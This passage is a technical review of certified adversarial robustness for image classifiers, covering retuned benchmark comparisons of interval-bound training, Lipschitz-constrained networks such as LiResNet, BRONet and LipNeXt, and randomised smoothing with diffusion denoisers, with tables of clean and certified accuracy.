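Published comparisons usually copied results from earlier papers, which had used different training schedules and verifiers. For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods with the same network and verifier and searched systematically for good settings. They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using averages over a batch of images. In some code, these averages changed partway through a single weight update, so the attack and the clean loss effectively used different networks.

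Nearly every method improved, and the older ones often improved most. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best recent method's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 points, though its clean accuracy was still almost six points higher. At 2/255, MTL-IBP kept a lead of more than eight points in certified accuracy, so mixing does help at small radii.

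Propagation tightness also explains why the two radii differ. At the smaller radii, certified accuracy rose consistently as tightness fell, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At larger radii, this pattern did not hold, and loosening the bounds could reduce certified accuracy.

Different methods tended to fail on the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, all six certified methods failed on 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about zero. The same pattern appeared with other datasets, architectures and verifiers, which suggests that some images are inherently hard to certify and that new variants of the loss may not help with them.

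### Comparing whole trade-off curves

*CTBENCH* still reports one network per method, which reflects a choice about how much clean accuracy to give up for certified accuracy. If one method has 80% clean and 63% certified accuracy and another has 78% and 64%, neither is better on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared each method's Pareto front, the set of results for which no other setting of that method improves one measure without worsening the other.

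An automated search ran three times for each method and benchmark, with 100 training runs each time. It adjusted the method's own weight, the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the radius used in training and other settings. Fast, incomplete verifiers estimated certified accuracy during the search, and a complete verifier then evaluated the best networks.

The next table compares their results with those of *CTBENCH*, again listing clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second. Kaulen and colleagues list two networks per method for each benchmark, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP is the older method that uses a tighter relaxation for the output.

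| Method and study | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, *CTBENCH* | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| IBP, Kaulen | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP, *CTBENCH* | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| CROWN-IBP, Kaulen | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR, *CTBENCH* | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
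| SABR, Kaulen | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, *CTBENCH* | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Many earlier results clearly came from undertuned methods. SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rose by almost eight points over the *CTBENCH* figure, and its clean accuracy rose by ten. CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. One reason is that later studies had stopped shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified one, although this shift helped both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

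At the small radii, SABR gave the best results for high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, one SABR network reached 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP's best certified result was 30.67%, with 39.75% clean accuracy. The two methods differed little on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, all four methods produced some of the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy and differed only modestly, so there has been little progress at this radius since the early IBP methods.

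All these figures are probably too optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings on the test set, which favours settings that suit those images. When they instead chose settings on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Having fewer images to train on may explain some of the drop, but published results still overstate how well these methods work on new images.

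Verification also needs a lot of compute. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the front unchanged, so future comparisons could use much less compute.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 try to recover some of the accuracy that certified training loses. One is CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026). It first trains a teacher network with ordinary adversarial training. It then trains a second network of the same design with CC-IBP, adding a penalty for differing from the teacher in the values just before the final layer. The penalty covers a range of possible values for the second network, and CC-IBP's weight α widens or narrows that range. The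 resulting networks are much easier to certify than the teacher.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists 81.55% clean and 64.60% certified accuracy for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The paper's own method, AD-CERT, reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy in the same setting. At 8/255, AD-CERT reached 53.69% clean and 35.84% certified accuracy.

These certified accuracies are slightly higher than those in the tables above, but the advantage over well-tuned older methods is small. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, one SABR network had 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255. CC-Dist's certified accuracy was half a point higher, and its clean accuracy was slightly lower. Kaulen and colleagues don't count differences of up to half a point as significant, because retraining with the same settings can change results by that much.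 A comparison of whole fronts would show whether teachers add more than careful tuning does.

### Certified losses as a defence against attacks

Certified training usually produces networks that are less robust to actual attacks than the best adversarial training does. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) asked whether the losses used in certified training could improve robust accuracy when tuned for that purpose. They noticed that networks trained with multi-step attacks have lower IBP losses than those trained with one-step attacks. Adding an IBP term to one-step training might therefore provide some of the benefit of the extra steps.

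MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting in most tests. With FGSM on CIFAR-10, both prevented it at 8/255 and 24/255. However, MTL-IBP was hard to tune on deep networks, because the IBP loss of these networks can be enormous at the start of training. For example, if the attack loss is 2, the IBP loss is ten billion and α = 0.01, MTL-IBP's loss is about 100 million and the attack hardly affects it, while Exp-IBP's loss is about 2.5. On a dataset of house numbers, MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255, which N-FGSM alone had avoided.

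De Palma and colleagues also proposed a simpler penalty, ForwAbs. It removes the minus signs from all the weights, leaves out the ReLUs, and passes the width of the input interval through the layers:

w₁ = 2ε · |W₁| · 1, then w_k = |W_k| · w_(k−1)

Here 1 is a list of ones, W_k is the weight matrix of layer k, and w_k contains the interval widths after that layer. The penalty is the sum of the final widths multiplied by a chosen constant. Computing it takes one extra pass through the network, compared with about two for IBP.

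The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a seven-layer network after 160 epochs. ForwAbs used N-FGSM as its attack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| Five-step PGD | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
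| Ten-step PGD | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

IBP, which trains without attacks, had the highest robust accuracy of these methods on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 24/255, though its lead over ten-step PGD at 16/255 was within the margin of error. IBP bounds alone certified 21.62% of images at 16/255, so nearly every image that the network classified correctly under attack was also provably robust.

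This result has limited practical value. A network that gives every image the same label has a robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, so 16.73% is a weak defence. The radius of 24/255 is also three times the 8/255 at which some attacked images already mislead people. At 8/255, ten-step PGD was almost 11 points more robust than IBP. Multi-step training also remained ahead on CIFAR-100, where ELLE, the one-step method that penalises curvature, beat the certified losses at every radius tested.

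## How does limiting a network's sensitivity certify its predictions?

A Lipschitz certificate relies on one number for the whole network, its Lipschitz constant L, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. Once L is known, certifying a prediction takes one ordinary pass through the network, whereas IBP has to compute new bounds for every image and radius. Lipschitz certificates usually cover ℓ2 perturbations, while interval-based certificates cover ℓ∞ ones.

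### From a margin to a radius

If an attacker moves the input by a Euclidean distance r, the list of logits moves by at most L × r. To change the label, the attacker has to close the margin m between the correct class and some other class. The shortest way to do this is to lower the correct logit by m/2 and raise the other by m/2, which moves the logits by √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

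r = m / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the radius is about 0.141, or 36/255, which is a standard test radius.

A large margin alone guarantees nothing. Multiplying every logit by 10 makes the margin ten times larger, but it does the same to L, so the radius stays the same. As Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, most standard networks have some finite Lipschitz constant, but after ordinary training nobody knows its value, and simple estimates of it are far too high to be useful. A certified network needs a constant that is both known and small relative to its margins. (The same argument can guarantee that a detector rejects every successful attack within a radius, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*.)

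An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is small. If an attacker spreads it evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by only 0.65 on the 0–255 pixel scale. On an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide, each changes by 0.09. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 contains perturbations with ℓ2 length up to 1.74, about 12 times as long. Certified accuracy at 36/255 in ℓ2 is therefore not comparable with that of interval-based training at 2/255 or 8/255 in ℓ∞.

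### Why multiplying layer constants gives a loose bound

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so researchers usually compute one constant per layer and multiply them. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch an input. For a ReLU, it is 1. The product is an upper bound on the network's constant because each layer can enlarge a change by at most its own constant.

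But the product can be too large, because a layer may not receive the input it stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves the first value and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the original input and have a constant of 1.

Orthogonal layers avoid this mismatch. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves the length of every vector, and a product of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The activation function should also preserve length where possible. ReLU discards negative values, so most of these networks use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs and keeps them all.

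Preserving the length of a change matters because shrinking it makes the certified radius smaller than necessary. If each of 12 layers passes on only 90% of a change, the logits move by just 0.28 per unit of input change. This shrinks the network's margins, but the certificate still assumes that the logits could move by 1, so it certifies much smaller radii than the network's actual sensitivity would allow.

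### Computing a tighter bound

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, keep ordinary layers and improve the bound. Their method, LipLT, uses the fact that a ReLU never slopes downwards. It splits the function in two:

ReLU(v) = v/2 + |v|/2

The v/2 part is linear, so LipLT can merge it with the weight matrices on either side, and the |v|/2 part has a constant of only ½. For two weight matrices with a ReLU between them, this gives

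L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖

which is never higher than the plain product ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. With a ReLU between the two layers of the doubling and halving example, the bound falls from 4 to 2.5, although the true constant is still 1. Deeper networks need a calculation for every run of consecutive layers, so the number of calculations grows with the square of the depth, but a graphics processor can do many of them in parallel. If both matrices are orthogonal, the two formulas agree and LipLT gains nothing.

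Fazlyab and colleagues also bound the difference between each pair of logits directly. With z for the logits and L_yj for the constant of the difference between the correct class y and a wrong class j, the certified radius is

R = min over j of (z_y − z_j) / L_yj

The training loss adds to cross-entropy a penalty that shrinks as R grows. The penalty applies only to correctly classified images and uses a smooth minimum so that every wrong class affects the gradient. It therefore favors a greater distance from the decision boundary in input space, which a larger logit margin alone does not ensure.

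On an MNIST network, the two refinements reduced the average constant for a pair of classes from 2,760, using layer products and the usual factor of √2, to 64, using LipLT on each pair. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, layer products certified barely 1% of the test images, while the tighter bounds certified 63.37%.

On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the method reached 74.82% clean and 64.16% certified accuracy, compared with 77.4% and 60.7% for the best earlier network of the same design. On Tiny-ImageNet, the paper's table lists 17.98% certified accuracy, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method, although Fazlyab and colleagues call their results on par with the state of the art. The number of class pairs may partly explain the gap, since CIFAR-10's ten classes form 45 pairs and Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes form 19,900. They acknowledge that pairwise bounds take a lot of computation when there are many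 classes.

### Linear residual blocks

The other approach is to design layers whose product is already tight. In 2023, the best certified networks of this kind were still fairly shallow, because deeper ones did not certify more images. Ordinary deep networks rely on residual blocks, which add a small network g to a copy of the input:

r(x) = x + g(x)

If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the residual block x + g(x) is 1 + K. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that this bound is exact only if x and g(x) point in the same direction, and that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Suppose g turns every vector by a right angle and halves its length. The block then stretches its input by a factor of √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, but the bound is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Twelve such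 blocks stretch it by a factor of about 3.8, but the bound is about 130.

The remedy is to make g a single convolution and put the activation after the block. The block x + Conv(x) is then linear and equals one convolution with slightly different weights, so its Lipschitz constant is easy to estimate directly. The block can compute only what a plain convolution can, but adding the input back makes deep networks easier to train.

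The resulting architecture, LiResNet, benefits from depth. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, going from 6 to 18 blocks raised its certified accuracy from 65.5% to 66.6%. Conventional residual networks stayed at about 60%. Networks without the copied input fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12, and failed to train with 18.

### EMMA: pushing every class away at once

LiResNet controls its Lipschitz constant through the loss, using an earlier method, GloRo. GloRo raises the logit of each wrong class by the most it could gain on the predicted class within the radius, and certifies the prediction if the predicted class still has the highest logit. The original GloRo loss accounts only for the closest competing class, which keeps changing when there are many classes. Early in training, it differed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of Tiny-ImageNet images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.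 Training against one class could therefore undo earlier progress against another.

Hu and colleagues therefore proposed EMMA (efficient margin maximisation), which raises all the wrong logits together:

L = −ln [ exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_i + ε_i · K_i) ]

Here f_i is the logit of class i, f_y is the logit of the correct class, and K_i is the constant for the difference between them. The sum includes the correct class, with nothing added to its logit. For each wrong class, ε_i is the radius that the network can currently certify against that class, (f_y − f_i)/K_i, limited to the range from zero to the target radius ε.

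Suppose the correct class's logit f_y is 1.0, every K_i is 1 and the target radius is 0.141. A wrong class with a logit of 0.5 is farther away than the target radius, so EMMA raises its logit by the full 0.141. A logit of 0.95 rises only to 1.0, where it ties with the correct class. A wrong class at 1.2 already beats the correct class, so EMMA adds nothing and training works on the ordinary error first. EMMA treats ε_i as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise the adjusted 0.95 logit would be a copy of the correct logit, and the original would drop out of the loss.

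Replacing the older GloRo loss with EMMA raised a LiResNet's certified accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. EMMA therefore helped most on datasets with many classes, as intended.

On ImageNet, LiResNet reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues believe these were the first deterministic certificates at that scale. Randomised smoothing had certified ImageNet networks before, but its guarantees are probabilistic. It also took about 100,000 runs of the network to certify one image, so researchers usually tested only 1% of the validation images. Checking all 50,000 images with LiResNet took under a minute.

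### What the 2024 recipe changed

LiResNet gained little from having more than about a dozen blocks, and even at that size it could not fit all of its CIFAR-10 training images. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) concluded that such networks lack capacity and searched for better ways to add it. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 after each successive change.

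| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with generated images | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| + eight large dense layers near the end | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| + orthogonal weights in the layer before them | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| + orthogonal residual weights in the eight dense layers | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| + better use of generated images | 78.1% | 50.1% |

A dense layer connects every input value to every output value, so it adds millions of weights but little computation. Ordinary networks use few dense layers because they encourage overfitting, which was less of a risk here. Using 16 dense layers instead of eight added less than half a point. Blocks that mix distant parts of the image, used as a substitute for attention, changed the results by at most 0.3 points.

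The recipe makes the dense layers orthogonal by adding the identity matrix to the weights and then applying an efficient form of the Gram–Schmidt process, which turns a set of vectors into perpendicular ones of length 1. The choice of method had little effect on the score. The matrix exponential, another way of making weights orthogonal, gave the same 78.1% on CIFAR-10 but took 51 seconds per epoch instead of 32. Ordinary dense layers with a GloRo penalty reached 77.0%.

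Adding generated images to the training data had a larger effect. With real images only, the final network reached a certified accuracy of 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on CIFAR-100. Training on three generated images for every real one raised this to 78.1% and 50.1%, while generated images alone gave 75.4% and 47.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its capacity on odd or borderline examples.

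The extra layers also seem to help more when the network trains on generated images. Without those images, the recipe's certified accuracy was only 2.3 points higher than the original LiResNet's on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points higher on CIFAR-100. With them, the architectural changes in the table added 5.6 and 5.0 points.

These images depend indirectly on outside data, because the recipe discards the 20% that a classifier scores as least convincing, and that classifier was trained on 940 million other photographs. The filter had a small effect, 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

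### Block reflector layers

The recipe made only its dense layers orthogonal, because doing the same for convolutions took too much computation. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, made this more practical. Their layer computes its weights from a smaller matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This is a reflection that reverses the part of the input lying along V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which has the same length. W is orthogonal for any V with independent columns, so ordinary training can adjust V freely. For convolutions, the method first applies a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and then uses the formula on each matrix.

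Some earlier orthogonal convolutions used a truncated series or repeated approximations, which can leave the weights slightly non-orthogonal. Block reflectors need neither, and a narrow V saves time and memory. However, a single layer can represent only some orthogonal matrices, since every W of this form is also symmetric.

The accompanying loss gives less weight to images that already have large margins. It subtracts an offset from the correct class's logit, converts the logits to probabilities, and multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the correct class's probability. With β = 2, this factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.9.

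On ImageNet at a perturbation radius of 36/255, the new loss raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%. Changing how the network shrinks the image internally then raised it to 37.1%. Block reflectors, the layer the paper is named for, raised it to 37.6%, contributing about half a point of the 2.3-point gain. Adding two million generated images to the training data brought the resulting network, BRONet, to 40.7%.

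### LipNeXt and networks with billions of weights

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal matrices and changes each one only by multiplying it by a small rotation. Each matrix therefore stays orthogonal, with no need to convert free weights into orthogonal ones. Computing an exact rotation is slow, but training steps in large networks are so small that a few terms of a series are usually accurate enough. The errors still build up, so at the end of every epoch the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

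Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and then mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. A shift only rearranges values, so it preserves length. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that acts on one channel and wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, apart from a possible change of sign, so replacing convolutions with shifts loses less than it might seem to.

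These operations work with low-precision arithmetic, which makes training much faster. A LipNeXt with a billion weights took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, while a BRONet with 86 million weights took 10.5 minutes.

The table gives the clean accuracy of the largest version of each main network, followed by its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Network | Generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
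|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | No | 81.3% / 66.9% | 55.2% / 38.3% | 45.6% / 35.0% |
| BRONet, 2025 | No | 81.6% / 70.6% | 54.3% / 40.2% | 49.3% / 37.6% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | No | 85.0% / 73.2% | 57.4% / 44.1% | 57.0% / 41.2% |
| LiResNet, 2023 | Yes | 82.1% / 70.1% | 55.5% / 41.5% | Not reported |
| Recipe, 2024 | Yes | 87.0% / 78.1% | 62.1% / 50.1% | 49.0% / 38.3% |
| BRONet, 2025 | Yes | 87.2% / 78.3% | 61.6% / 49.1% | 52.3% / 40.7% |
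| LipNeXt, 2026 | Yes | 92.7% / 81.7% | 63.6% / 55.2% | Not reported |

Without generated images, LipNeXt certified 3.6 points more than BRONet on ImageNet. When BRONet used generated images, it came within half a point of LipNeXt with less than a twentieth of the weights. The recipe's 50.1% on CIFAR-100 is uncertain because Lai and colleagues list its network at 48.4%, which would put BRONet slightly ahead.

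At an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the previous radius, a separately trained LipNeXt reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet. LiResNet reached 18.8% and 14.2%, though with only 51 million weights.

### Are the certificates sound?

The certificate is proved for exact numbers, but a computer estimates L with finite precision. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, the usual way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius too large. Underestimating the constant by 1% in each of 12 layers would inflate the radius by about 13%. Methods that approach the constant from above avoid this problem.

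The review also describes how Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in GloRo's published code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though the network had many adversarial examples within that radius. LiResNet and the recipe both use GloRo and the power method for their convolutions, so their certificates are worth checking with a safer estimator, although this doesn't show that their figures are wrong. LipNeXt doesn't need the power method for its orthogonal layers, but its low-precision arithmetic could introduce other errors.

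### Does the lost accuracy come from the constraint or from too little capacity?

Limiting L does not by itself restrict which labels a classifier can give, because dividing all the logits of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. Accuracy suffers only when the network is also trained to have margins large enough to certify. One theoretical reason for optimism even then is that certain 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, according to a 2025 result that Brau and colleagues cite. It is unknown whether this holds for several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

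Some of the lost accuracy comes from how training balances widening margins against correcting errors. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, found that a network with L fixed at 1 was much less accurate than one with L fixed at 32. A low L keeps the logits close together, so cross-entropy stays high even on correctly classified images, and training keeps widening their margins instead of correcting the remaining errors. Choosing L therefore has the same effect as choosing a temperature, a number that divides the logits in the loss. For example, AOL, an older CIFAR-10 network, had a clean accuracy of only 71.6%, ten points below BRONet's, but it certified 49.0% of images at a radius of 108/255, compared with 42.5% for BRONet.

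Lai and colleagues argue that the constraint itself limits capacity. They support this with a theorem showing that a network with a low Lipschitz constant can't have a training loss far below its test error, if the loss counts small margins as partial errors. This limits overfitting, but the training loss and test error could still both be low, so the theorem doesn't explain why these networks make so many errors.

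The experiments give better evidence that capacity and data matter. Dense layers and generated images raised clean and certified accuracy together, so the gains were not just a trade-off between the two. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 26.2% when LipNeXt's width was doubled, and to 30.0% when it was doubled again. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers. On the small CIFAR datasets, the largest LipNeXt networks were limited by a lack of data, and without generated images they overfit, with clean accuracy still rising while certified accuracy fell.

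On CIFAR-10, the loss in clean accuracy is now small. LipNeXt's 92.7% is less than four points below the 96.3% of the undefended network that Sitawarin and colleagues tested. On ImageNet, the gap is 23 points, and going from one billion to two billion weights added only 1.1 points of clean accuracy. More data may help, as it did for BRONet, but the constraint rules out some of the best components of modern classifiers. Standard self-attention, the core of a vision transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of it. Hu and colleagues tried several in 2023, but none certified as many images as LiResNet. Brau and colleagues still knew of no competitive certified transformer in October 2026.

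## What does adding random noise guarantee?

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier, even one whose Lipschitz constant nobody can compute, whereas a Lipschitz certificate needs a network whose sensitivity is known to be low. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. Researchers call the original network the base classifier and the vote over noisy copies the smoothed classifier.

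A tiny perturbation can flip the base classifier's answer, but it can change the vote over noisy copies only slightly. The noisy copies of the original and perturbed images have nearly the same distribution, so the base classifier assigns each label in nearly the same proportion.

### From a share of votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this idea into an exact guarantee. Suppose the base classifier gives the winning class to a noisy copy with probability at least p, and p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

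R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input value, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, the radius is therefore about 1.16 when p = 0.99 and 0.64 when p = 0.9.

The proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the attacked image. It assumes only that the base classifier gives the winning label to at least 99% of the first group, and it considers the worst classifier for which this is true. That classifier makes its 1% of errors at the points that are much more common in the second group than in the first, which are the points furthest in the direction of the perturbation. Its decision boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to the perturbation.

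Only the position along the attacker's direction now matters, and the noise along it follows a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, the worst-case boundary lies 1.16 from the original image. Moving the image toward that boundary lowers the winner's share of the vote from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1.0, and 50% at 1.16, where the winner can lose.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. A network may be robust beyond its certified radius, but proving this would require more information about it.

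### What sampling can establish

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and 100,000 new ones to count how often the network predicts it. They then calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the network predicts that class for 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, using this bound instead of the observed 99% lowers the radius at σ = 0.5 only from 1.163 to 1.145. If it does so for 990 of 1,000 copies, the radius falls to about 0.99.

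The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the true probability might be slightly below 1. The best available lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Sampling would certify only this radius even for a classifier that gives every possible input the same label, though no perturbation could change its output. The limit is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 4.3σ with a million, so using ten times as many copies adds only about half a σ.

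### Why more noise is not always better

A larger σ raises this ceiling. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95. But noise also obscures the picture. At σ = 0.5, it typically moves each pixel value by half its range. On an ImageNet photograph, noise at this level has an ℓ2 length of about 194, more than 160 times the certified radius of 1.16.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% clean accuracy with σ = 0.25 and certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, clean accuracy fell to 57%, and they certified 37% at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and they certified 12% at a radius of 3.

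These networks had trained on noisy images. Without such training, most networks can't recognise the noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) tested smoothing at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 networks. Sampling confirmed that the network assigned most noisy copies to the correct class for 63.4% of images when it had trained with noise, and for 8.4% when it had not.

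### Removing the noise before classification

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining the classifier by training a separate network to remove the noise and putting it in front of an existing classifier. The certificate still holds because the theorem allows any base classifier, including a denoiser and a classifier joined together.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. As in DiffPure, the purifier without certificates, the model expects an image scaled by √α with noise of variance 1 − α, whereas smoothing adds its noise to an image at full strength. The two match after rescaling if

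σ² = (1 − α) / α

so the method finds the step with the right α, rescales the noisy image, and asks the model for its best estimate of the clean one. For example, noise with σ = 1 on the model's scale from −1 to 1 corresponds to α = 0.5.

Unlike in DiffPure, the diffusion model runs only once per noisy copy. One step is also more accurate here than several. Carlini and colleagues suggest this is because each further step adds some noise and so loses information about the original image.

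Without retraining, the method certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at a radius of 1. The best earlier results were 57.0% and 44.6%. LipNeXt's deterministic certificates covered 22.4% at a radius of 1. At a radius of 3, however, the method certified only 13.1%, ten points below the best network trained for smoothing. Part of the gain at small radii probably comes from the classifier, a large network trained on extra data, with 88.6% accuracy on clean images.

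### Choosing the noise level for each image

Published tables usually give the best result at each radius across several noise levels σ. No single classifier achieves all these results, because its user would need to know in advance which σ suits each image. Choosing σ separately for each image is risky, since an attacker might change the choice of σ as well as the label. Later research showed that some early schemes that chose σ this way had invalid certificates.

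*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) presents a valid way to combine several noise levels in one classifier. The classifier starts with the highest noise level and returns a class if it has more than half the votes. Otherwise it moves to the next lower level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority. The same diffusion model removes the noise at every level.

The certificate has to rule out two kinds of failure. An attacker might overturn the majority at the level that gave the answer, or might create a majority for a wrong class at a higher level that had been undecided. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of

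σ_k · Φ⁻¹(p) and σ_j · Φ⁻¹(1 − q)

where level k gave the answer, p is a lower bound on the winner's share there, and q is an upper bound on a wrong class's share at a higher level j. The second expression takes its lowest value over all such classes and levels.

Suppose that at σ = 1, "cat" gets 45% of the votes and "dog" 30%. Neither has a majority, so the classifier moves on to σ = 0.5, where "cat" gets 95%. The votes at σ = 0.5 alone would give a certified radius of 0.82, but a perturbation of length 0.52 might give "dog" a majority at σ = 1, so the certified radius is 0.52.

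Jeong and Shin also fine-tuned the diffusion model, because a confident mistake at a high noise level can't be corrected at a lower one. When the classifier gives two noisy copies of a training image the same wrong label, an extra loss pushes the two predictions apart. Errors then tend to produce a split vote, which passes the image to a lower noise level. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies per level. Accuracy at radius 0 is the share of images the classifier labeled correctly without abstaining.

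| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level, σ = 0.25 | 78.8% | 61.4% | Impossible | Impossible |
| One level, σ = 0.5 | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | Impossible |
| One level, σ = 1 | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Three levels | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 14.6% |
| Three levels, fine-tuned | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 14.1% |

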